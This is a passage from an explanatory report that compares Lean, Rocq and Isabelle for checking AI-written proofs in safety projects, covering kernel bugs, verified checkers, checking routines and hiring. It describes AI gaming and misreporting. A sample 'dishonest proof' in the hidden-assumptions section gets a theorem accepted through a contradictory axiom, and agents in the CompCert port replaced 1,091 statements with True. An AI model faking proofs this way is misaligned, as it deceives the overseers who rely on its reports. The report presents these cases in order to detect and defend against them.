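He also thinks that systems with proof terms tend to put too much into their kernels. Lean's kernel handles nested inductive types directly, and Rocq's handles pattern matching and recursive functions. Isabelle builds all of these from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. Suppose a safety team wants to define the states an agent can reach from a starting state. For any set of states X, let

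```
F(X) = {start} ∪ {t : the agent can step from some s in X to t}
```

A set X is closed if F(X) ⊆ X, meaning that X contains the start and no step leads out of it. Isabelle can define the reachable states, R, as the intersection of all closed sets, but it then has to prove that R is closed too. R is contained in every closed set X, and enlarging the input to F never removes anything from its output, so F(R) ⊆ F(X) ⊆ X. F(R) is therefore contained in every closed set, and so in their intersection, R.

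Isabelle's tools carry out this kind of proof automatically, and the kernel checks the result. A bug in those tools would normally make the proof fail. In Lean, the team would declare the reachable states as an inductive definition, and the kernel would check the definition's form before accepting it. A bug in that check can make a false statement provable, as it did in July.

De Moura's postmortem came out two days after Paulson's post and answers its main point without mentioning the post. The false proof needed different bugs in two programs, so he argues that independent checking still works if users keep both programs up to date. He also reports that nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes found with OpenAI's help. This only partly weakens Paulson's claim, because people found those mistakes by searching the kernel for them, and nanoda has apparently not yet exposed a false proof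 that somebody had offered as genuine.

The same episode shows that a second checker has to be written independently of the first. The checker lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the kernel's code.

Proof terms also help when the proof comes from an untrusted source, because a checker can read them in a separate process where the AI's code never runs. After the Collatz bug, some people suggested restricting Lean's metaprograms, but de Moura points out that an attacker could still alter the stored files or the computer's memory. Isabelle files can contain programs too, and these run in the same process as the kernel. By default, Isabelle stores no proof that a team could recheck elsewhere.

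Paulson advises anyone whose main concern is soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, whose record he considers better than Isabelle's. He describes Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, as the ultimate choice.

### Lean's verified checkers

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced in October that Lean comes with four more checkers: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent, under Breitner's heavy supervision.

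The proof relies on a model of Lean's logic in set theory. The model interprets each type as a set, and each term of that type as a member of the set. It interprets `False` as the empty set. Since a proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set, there can't be one. The argument runs:

```
con-leche accepts a development
  ⟹  the development has a model in set theory
  ⟹  the development contains no proof of False
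```

This rules out the kind of programming mistake that caused the Collatz bug, without slowing checking down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads, and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Trusting con-leche still requires assuming that the set theory is consistent and that the official kernel was right to accept the proof about con-leche. The second assumption is somewhat circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if that particular proof exploited it. The compiler and runtime used to run con-leche could also contain mistakes, as the Trail of Bits example shows. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, Claude tested a verified Lean compression library with more than 105 million runs on generated inputs. The most serious problem it found was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the library's proofs assume to be correct.

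Con-ron, a Rust version of con-leche, reduces the risk from compiler and runtime bugs. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, the Rust-to-Lean tool described earlier, to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Because Rust has a different compiler and runtime, a bug in either is unlikely to make both checkers accept the same invalid proof.

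Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory, extended with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals, is consistent. These cardinals are the very large infinite sets that Fallenstein and Kumar relied on in their work on successor agents. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on this earlier result and shows that Lean and the extended set theory can prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Isabelle's higher-order logic needs much weaker assumptions, since ordinary set theory can prove it consistent. Few mathematicians seriously doubt either foundation, so this difference shouldn't decide a safety project's choice.

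Con-leche also partly resembles Paulson's approach. Breitner first tried to build a checker that would justify every step inside a small LCF-style system for set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he abandoned it because it was too slow. The attempt also produced a tool that constructs all of Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold, which is close to what Isabelle has always done. Lean's developers are also simplifying the logic that the official kernel has to implement.

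In November, when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean, people used con-leche to help check it. Size is now a bigger obstacle to checking. De Moura says the current method of exporting a whole development and rechecking it does not scale to the largest developments, which exceed 50 million lines. A safety team that lets agents write without limit could end up with a proof that only the official kernel can check in practice.

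### Checkers for Rocq and Isabelle

Rocq comes with a separate program, `rocqchk`, that rechecks compiled files. It detects some tampering, but it shares much of its code with the kernel, so the two can have the same bug.

The closest equivalent to con-leche is MetaRocq, a description of Rocq's logic written in Rocq. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues used it to build a type checker and proved that the checker accepts only terms that are correctly typed under that description. In a later version, they also proved that it accepts all such terms. The published checker leaves out the module system and a few other features. They also assume that computation in the logic always terminates, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Finally, they take the test for safe recursion as given. Paulson blames recursion and pattern matching for a number of Rocq's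 soundness bugs, so MetaRocq leaves one of the riskier parts unverified.

Isabelle can record proof terms if the user turns this option on. In 2021 Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalized Isabelle's basic logic, wrote a checker for these terms and proved that the checker follows the logic's rules. They ran it on proofs from several Isabelle theories but described it as inefficient, so it is better suited to a small, important development than to millions of lines of proof.

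As of December 2026, Lean has the best tools for rechecking a proof from an untrusted AI. This would have been harder to argue a year earlier, because Lean's most widely used independent checker had no correctness proof. For proofs the team writes itself, all three kernels are probably more reliable than the team's definitions.

### Hidden assumptions

An AI can also get a theorem accepted by assuming what it was supposed to prove. Here is a dishonest proof about the guard from the first section:

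```lean
axiom action_ok {A : Type} (allowed : A → Bool) (a : A) : allowed a = true

theorem shield_safe {A : Type} (allowed : A → Bool) (fallback a : A) :
    allowed (shield allowed fallback a) = true :=
  action_ok allowed _

#print axioms shield_safe
```

The first line assumes as an axiom that every action passes every test. The theorem then looks better than the original because it no longer requires the fallback to be allowed. Lean's kernel accepts the theorem, since its conclusion follows from the axiom. But the axiom is contradictory. If `allowed` rejects everything, the axiom implies that false equals true, and anything follows from that. The last line lists `action_ok` among the theorem's assumptions, which reveals that the proof depends on it.

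Lean's manual warns that the editor's check marks appear even if a theorem depends on an unfinished proof elsewhere. `#print axioms` also reveals this dependency. For most projects, it should list only Lean's three standard axioms. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, for a verified reader of the YAML data format, allows only those three and bans `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. In the Lean community's chat archive, Jason Rute accepts that an axiom may sometimes stand for an important known result that is too hard to formalize, but thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

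Some tactics run compiled code to do a long calculation and accept the answer, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. Since version 4.29.0, Lean has recorded each such calculation as a separate axiom. External checkers can't confirm these calculations, so a safety project that wants a second check has to avoid these tactics.

In Rocq, `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms and unfinished proofs a theorem depends on, along with any disabled kernel checks. Isabelle's `thm_oracles` lists skipped proofs and results that Isabelle accepted from outside the kernel. It does not list axioms, so a reviewer should also search the source files for `axiomatization`, the command that adds them.

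Isabelle's build command is supposed to reject any file that contains `sorry`, but in Isabelle2025-1, released in December 2025, a mix-up of options stopped it from doing so. The kernel still worked correctly, but a team that checked only for a successful build could have accepted an unfinished proof. Makarius Wenzel (2026) announced a replacement in January in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, the first time since 2013 that one release had to supersede another in this way.

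### Is it the intended theorem?

Buzzard's post on the Xena blog asks four questions about Lean code, particularly when AI has written it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A person still has to answer the first question. The second is harder than it sounds for a very large project, and compiling AI-written code can be dangerous because the code may delete files, so Buzzard uses a sandbox. The third covers hidden assumptions, and the checkers described above address the fourth.

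His example is a wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3, for all natural numbers a, b and c. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well formed, although it is false. A short proof shows the problem:

```lean
import Mathlib

example : ¬ ∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  intro h
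  exact h 3 (by norm_num) 0 0 0 (by norm_num)
```

The proof derives a contradiction by applying the statement to n = 3 and three zeros. Requiring a and b to be positive fixes the theorem.

Nobody could prove the false version, so someone would notice this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove wouldn't be caught this way, as when agents replaced 1,091 statements with `True` during the CompCert port. A statement can also be correct but weaker than its description suggests. Buzzard notes that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knows only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had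 checked the main theorem.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a rough idea of how often each problem occurs. Instances of an AI model write the site, and they applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled with the newest version of Lean, and the agents corrected 13 statements on the site that claimed more than the files proved. The sample is small and the AI audited its own work, but the result fits Paulson's experience that soundness bugs are seldom what spoils a result.

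A team can test a specification much as programmers test code, by trying it on cases with known answers. The guard's specification should reject a guard that does nothing:

```lean
def no_guard {A : Type} (_allowed : A → Bool) (_fallback a : A) : A := a

example : ¬ ∀ (allowed : Bool → Bool) (fallback a : Bool),
    allowed fallback = true →
    allowed (no_guard allowed fallback a) = true := by
  intro h
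  have bad := h id true false rfl
  simp [no_guard] at bad
```

`no_guard` returns whatever action the agent proposes. The test uses two actions, `true` and `false`, and allows only `true`. The agent proposes `false` and `no_guard` returns it, so `no_guard` fails the specification, as it should. If an AI had added the assumption that the proposed action is already allowed, the test would fail and the team would know something was wrong.

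Another useful test is to prove that at least one realistic example satisfies all of a theorem's assumptions. This would catch a theorem about an overseer whose required properties contradict one another. Neither test can show that a definition of "harm" matches what people mean by the word, so someone who understands the application still has to read the definition.

### A checking routine for a safety project

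The same basic routine works in all three systems:

1. A person writes the definitions and the theorem statement, or reads every line of them, and puts them in a file that the AI can't change.
2. The team tests the specification on good, bad and realistic examples.
3. The AI writes its proof in a separate file.
4. The team builds everything from scratch in a sandbox, using a recorded version of the proof assistant and its libraries.
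5. The team lists the assumptions behind each main theorem.
6. A second checker examines the proof, if one can handle it.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the build must include the file with the main theorem. The early builds of the CompCert port did not include that file.

In Lean, a tool called comparator can do much of the checking of AI-written proofs. The team puts the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the AI supplies a "solution" file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it rechecks the proof and confirms that the theorem matches the challenge and that the proof uses only axioms the team has permitted. The sample configuration on Reservoir leaves nanoda, an independent proof checker, switched off, so the team should turn it on.

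The team can then run `lake check --paranoid`, available since Lean 4.35.0, which applies the official kernel and all four additional checkers. The team should still run `#print axioms` on each main theorem. Artificial Wasteland found that `lake check` reports the axioms of everything it exports, including Lean's own library, so its list can't show which axioms a particular theorem depends on. Even then, the team is trusting Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator and its own reading of the challenge file.

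Rocq has no exact equivalent of comparator in its standard tools, but a team can get part of the benefit with a short file of its own. Suppose that `Spec` is the trusted file and defines the guard and its specification, `shield_spec`, and that `Solution` contains the AI's proof:

```coq
Require Import Spec.
Require Solution.

Theorem checked : shield_spec.
Proof. exact Solution.shield_ok. Qed.

Print Assumptions checked.
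```

Rocq accepts `checked` only if the AI's theorem matches the trusted specification. Because Rocq reads `shield_spec` before it loads the AI's file, new notation in that file can't change what the specification means. If the proof uses no axioms, the last line prints "Closed under the global context". The team should then run `rocqchk` on the compiled files, outside the sandbox. If the result matters enough, the team could also ask the AI to use only the features that MetaRocq covers, but should expect this to take extra work.

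In Isabelle, the team can likewise define the specification in a trusted theory and derive it from the AI's lemma in a final theory. It should use Isabelle2025-2 or later, run `isabelle build` with the default setting that rejects `sorry`, and apply `thm_oracles` to the final result. Searching the AI's files for `axiomatization` and embedded ML code is also worthwhile, since most proofs about a safety property need neither. If a proof is short and something important depends on it, the team could record its proof terms and try Nipkow and Roßkopf's checker on them.

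## How does the choice affect hiring and training?

The checking routine above starts with a person reading every definition, so a project has to find or train at least one person who can do this. Most people who can learned how in the Lean, Rocq or Isabelle community, and few belong to more than one.

In *Thirty-Three Years of Mathematicians and Software Engineers*, Lincroft, Cho and colleagues (2024) counted the people in all three communities in the same way. They collected code contributions, mailing lists and chat messages up to May 2023, and matched names and email addresses to find people who appeared more than once.

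| Measure | Rocq | Lean | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted or contributed code | 3,152 | 2,546 | 2,170 |
| People who contributed code | 967 | 426 | 201 |
| Share of code contributors active in more than one three-month period | 54% | 48% | 72% |
| Most common specialties | Data structures, the system itself | Algebra | Logic |

The first row includes anyone who ever sent a message. This may inflate Rocq's total, because its mailing list also hosts general debates, such as a large one in 2021 about renaming the system. The second row probably understates Isabelle's figure, because outside contributors send their work to developers or editors, and their names don't always appear in the public record. The Archive of Formal Proofs alone now has 607 authors. Lean's code figures are for Lean 3, which Lean 4 has replaced.

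Nobody seems to have repeated the count since 2023, and Lean has grown a great deal in that time. Its forum had 12,000 accounts by August 2025, according to the forum thread *Are there many Lean users now?* (2025), though many of them may be inactive. Stanford AI for Lean's *Formalizing the future of mathematics* (2026) describes a student group that had about 90 members online that spring, but only 12 to 15 at its weekly meetings.

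### Where people learn each system

Lean is taught mainly to mathematicians. The Lean community's *Courses using Lean* lists 48 past and present courses. About two-thirds are tagged as mathematics, about a quarter as computer science, and a few as both. Instructors add their own courses, so the list is incomplete. The Simons Foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for two weeks in June 2025. In the second week they finished formalizing the prime number theorem, following a plan that already divided the proof into small steps.

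Rocq courses are mostly about programming languages and verification. The Rocq Prover website lists "Program Verification with Types and Logic" at Radboud University and "Software Foundations" at the University of Pennsylvania, among others. In the largest survey of Rocq users, de Almeida Borges, Casanueva Artís and colleagues analysed 466 responses from February 2022 (*Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users*, 2023). About two-thirds of the users they studied verified software, 54% of respondents worked in academia and 46% had a PhD. The organizers recruited mainly through Rocq's own forums, so casual users are probably underrepresented.

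Fewer places teach Isabelle. The seL4 project, which uses Isabelle for its proofs, recommends a course on it at UNSW Sydney. TU Munich's *Practical Course ‘Proof Assistants in Practice’* expects students to know some Isabelle already, while the University of Freiburg's *Lecture on Isabelle and Program Verification, Summer 2026* (2026) teaches it from the beginning. The University of Cambridge, where Isabelle began, covers both Isabelle and Lean in its 2025–26 *Proof Assistants* course.

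Some people who built Isabelle and Rocq now teach Lean too. Jasmin Blanchette, who co-wrote the guide to Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool, used Lean for a 2024 course in Munich. Christine Paulin, who extended Rocq's logic in 1991, helped teach a Lean course at Université Paris-Saclay in 2025. A project that prefers Isabelle or Rocq can therefore expect some graduates of the traditional centres for those systems to know Lean instead. There seem to be no enrolment figures showing how many new users each system gains in a year.

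### Who is hiring?

The Lean community's *job postings* archive has 22 discussions that were last active in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 76 in 2025. Judging by their titles, more than half of the 2025 discussions advertised academic posts. Others came from Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Huawei and Mistral AI. One discussion can advertise several jobs, and not all jobs require Lean. One 2024 advertisement was for a PhD in Isabelle. These figures show that demand for Lean users is growing, but without similar counts for Rocq and Isabelle, they don't show how far it exceeds demand for users of those systems.

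Safety organizations have advertised for Lean users, but also for people with more general skills. Singh (2025), in *Lean + AI Safety at the Beneficial AI Foundation*, recruited on the Lean forum for a project on provable AI safety with the physicist Max Tegmark. In February 2026 the foundation advertised for a research scientist with "significant experience in formal verification", ideally with a PhD. In its *Software Engineer* advertisement, the foundation seeks a very strong Rust programmer who is "verification curious", and whose tasks include connecting Verus, a verification tool for Rust, to Lean.

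A job board run by Effective Altruism lists a verification post at the foundation for $70,000 to $180,000 a year, and a "Lean Proof Contractor" post at Dovetail, a group that studies the mathematics of agents. The OpenAI Foundation is seeking a *Program Director, Formal Methods* with experience in fields such as compilers, systems security or verified hardware. That job pays $300,000 to $370,000, but the director would run a grant programme.

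AI companies differ in whether they ask for experience with a particular proof assistant. In *Researcher in Formal Methods for Physics at Axiomatic AI*, Letson (2026) asks for at least a year of experience with Lean. In *Hiring Lean 4 experts to create benchmark for AI models*, Ravi (2025) asks for strong Lean experience and a background in mathematics. Harmonic (2026) accepts practical experience with Lean, Rocq, Isabelle or Agda, although its AI system, Aristotle, writes its proofs in Lean. The person Harmonic hires will work out with customers which properties of their hardware or software matter, write these as specifications, and have Aristotle prove them.

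Verification companies also recruit from the Rocq community. Category Labs uses Rocq's Iris logic to verify blockchain software written in C++. Cryspen, which develops the Hax translator for Rust, advertised on both the Rocq and Lean forums. *Compiler and Verification Engineer Positions at Cryspen* (Karthik) lists Rust, OCaml, Rocq, CompCert or Lean as useful knowledge. In January 2026, Ho also sought people for the Lean-based Rust work that Microsoft uses (*Consultants to work on Aeneas verification tool*).

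None of these advertisements asks for Isabelle alone. That could mean that there is less competition to hire Isabelle users, or that there are few jobs for them and they have already moved to other systems, but the advertisements don't show which. The number of applicants doesn't help much either. Axiom, an AI company, received more than 1,000 applications in 2025, but it was also hiring machine-learning engineers.

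Another option is to hire people who have never used a proof assistant. In 2018 the seL4 team, then at the Australian research organization Data61, looked for people who knew functional programming, logic and basic C. Experience with Isabelle, HOL4 or Rocq was a bonus, and the team offered training on the job. This suits an organization whose experienced users have time to teach, but a safety group hiring its first verifier has no one to do the teaching.

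### Which skills carry over?

The hardest parts of specification are the same in all three systems. For example, someone who has learned to check whether a guard could satisfy its theorem by always returning the fallback can do this in any of them. Skill in choosing useful intermediate claims and setting up inductions also carries over.

For example, the induction in `run_safe`, from the section on Isabelle, works only if the starting state `s` is allowed to vary. The same is true in Lean and Rocq, and only the notation differs:

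```text
Isabelle:  proof (induction acts arbitrary: s)
Lean:      induction acts generalizing s
Rocq:      induction acts; intros s start
```

Isabelle and Lean have a keyword for this. In Rocq, the user gets the same effect by naming `s` only after `induction`. An experienced user of any of these systems will recognize the problem in the others and only has to look up how to write the solution.

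Knowledge of tactics and libraries transfers less easily. Similar names can mislead, because `simp` in Lean and Isabelle rewrites a goal using a large collection of known equations, whereas `simpl` in Rocq mainly carries out computations. A newcomer also has to learn each library's names and conventions.

Dependent types are another obstacle for Isabelle users who move to Lean or Rocq. People moving the other way have to remember to state as assumptions the conditions they used to put in types.

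Lincroft and colleagues found that only 26 of 1,566 code contributors had worked on more than one of the three systems. Nineteen had contributed to both Rocq and Lean, and six to both Rocq and Isabelle. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the similar logics of Rocq and Lean make it easier to learn both, but much of the difference comes from the size of the communities. About 4.5% of Lean's code contributors had also contributed to Rocq, compared with 3% of Isabelle's. These figures leave out people who use a second system without contributing to its code, so they don't show how hard it is to switch.

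### How long does retraining take?

Nobody appears to have measured how long it takes experienced users to switch proof assistants. Several people mentioned earlier have done it. Andres Erbsen worked in Rocq for years before testing program verification in Lean, Jason Gross has used both Agda and Rocq, and some of the people who built Iris in Rocq helped port it to Lean. None of the accounts of their work includes how long they took to become productive in the new system.

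The evidence about learning a first system is slightly better. Chalmers University of Technology's 2025 course *Theorem Proving in Lean* is 7.5 credits, which in Sweden means about five weeks of full-time study. Zhang, who had never used Lean, proved his convergence theorems for reinforcement learning in three months of part-time work with AI help. He already knew the mathematics well, so a new employee who has to learn both the mathematics and Lean might need much longer.

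Becoming an expert seems to take years. De Almeida Borges and colleagues surveyed Rocq users and found that those with more than five years' experience were 19 percentage points more likely to use automation tools than those with two to five years, after allowing for differences such as age and education. They were also 32 points more likely to use automatic checks that rerun their proofs after each change. Practice may not fully explain these differences, since people who like such tools may be more likely to keep using Rocq. AI help has also improved greatly since the survey.

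A project can get a more relevant estimate by giving a candidate a week to state and prove a small part of the project's work in the new system. The test should include finding a mistake in a definition, since an AI agent can do much of the proving.

### Can one expert and a team of agents do the work?

One expert directed the agents that ported CompCert to Lean, and two researchers led the xv6 proof. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents study a program, write specifications and prove theorems about it in Lean, with almost no human work. On three real codebases, they proved more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone autopilot. If a team needs so few people, it may not matter whether a prover's community has 2,000 members or 12,000.

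The bugs are strong evidence that the method is useful, because an engineer can confirm a bug without trusting the specification that exposed it. The number of theorems is weaker evidence, because if agents choose the specifications as well as the proofs, someone still has to check whether the theorems cover the behaviour that matters.

Employers who use AI heavily still pay people to check specifications and definitions. Category Labs wants someone who can speed up proofs with AI agents, but it reviews its top-level specifications by hand. In *Development of an EasyCrypt compatible Lean library (AI-supported)*, a 2026 advertisement for a cryptography researcher, RWTH Aachen expects "massive AI use" for proofs and human checks of all critical definitions. The university prefers Lean experience but also accepts Rocq or Isabelle.

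Mathlib's backlog shows that even Lean's large community doesn't have enough expert reviewers. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathematical Research Engineer, Mathlib Initiative*, a 2025 job advertisement, calls more review capacity "probably the biggest lever for advancing formal mathematics". A safety project would need less expertise to review each definition, because its definitions don't have to fit a general library. But agents can add definitions faster than any community can train people to review them.

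AI probably makes it easier to switch systems, since agents can write most of the tactics and search for library theorems. It helps less with reading a specification, because a reader who doesn't know the library's conventions may miss an important condition. Mathlib, for example, uses 0 for an average that doesn't exist. Someone retraining to review AI-written proofs should therefore spend more time on the definitions their project uses than on writing proofs by hand.

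Freer and Subramanian recommend that someone other than the writer read the specification, so a project whose only expert writes it also needs a second reader. This could be an outside reviewer hired for a few days, and a large community helps most in finding one. For a theorem about probability, a project can look among the many mathematicians who know Lean. For an operating system specification, people who have worked on seL4 or Rocq's verified kernels are likely to be more useful, though there are fewer of them.
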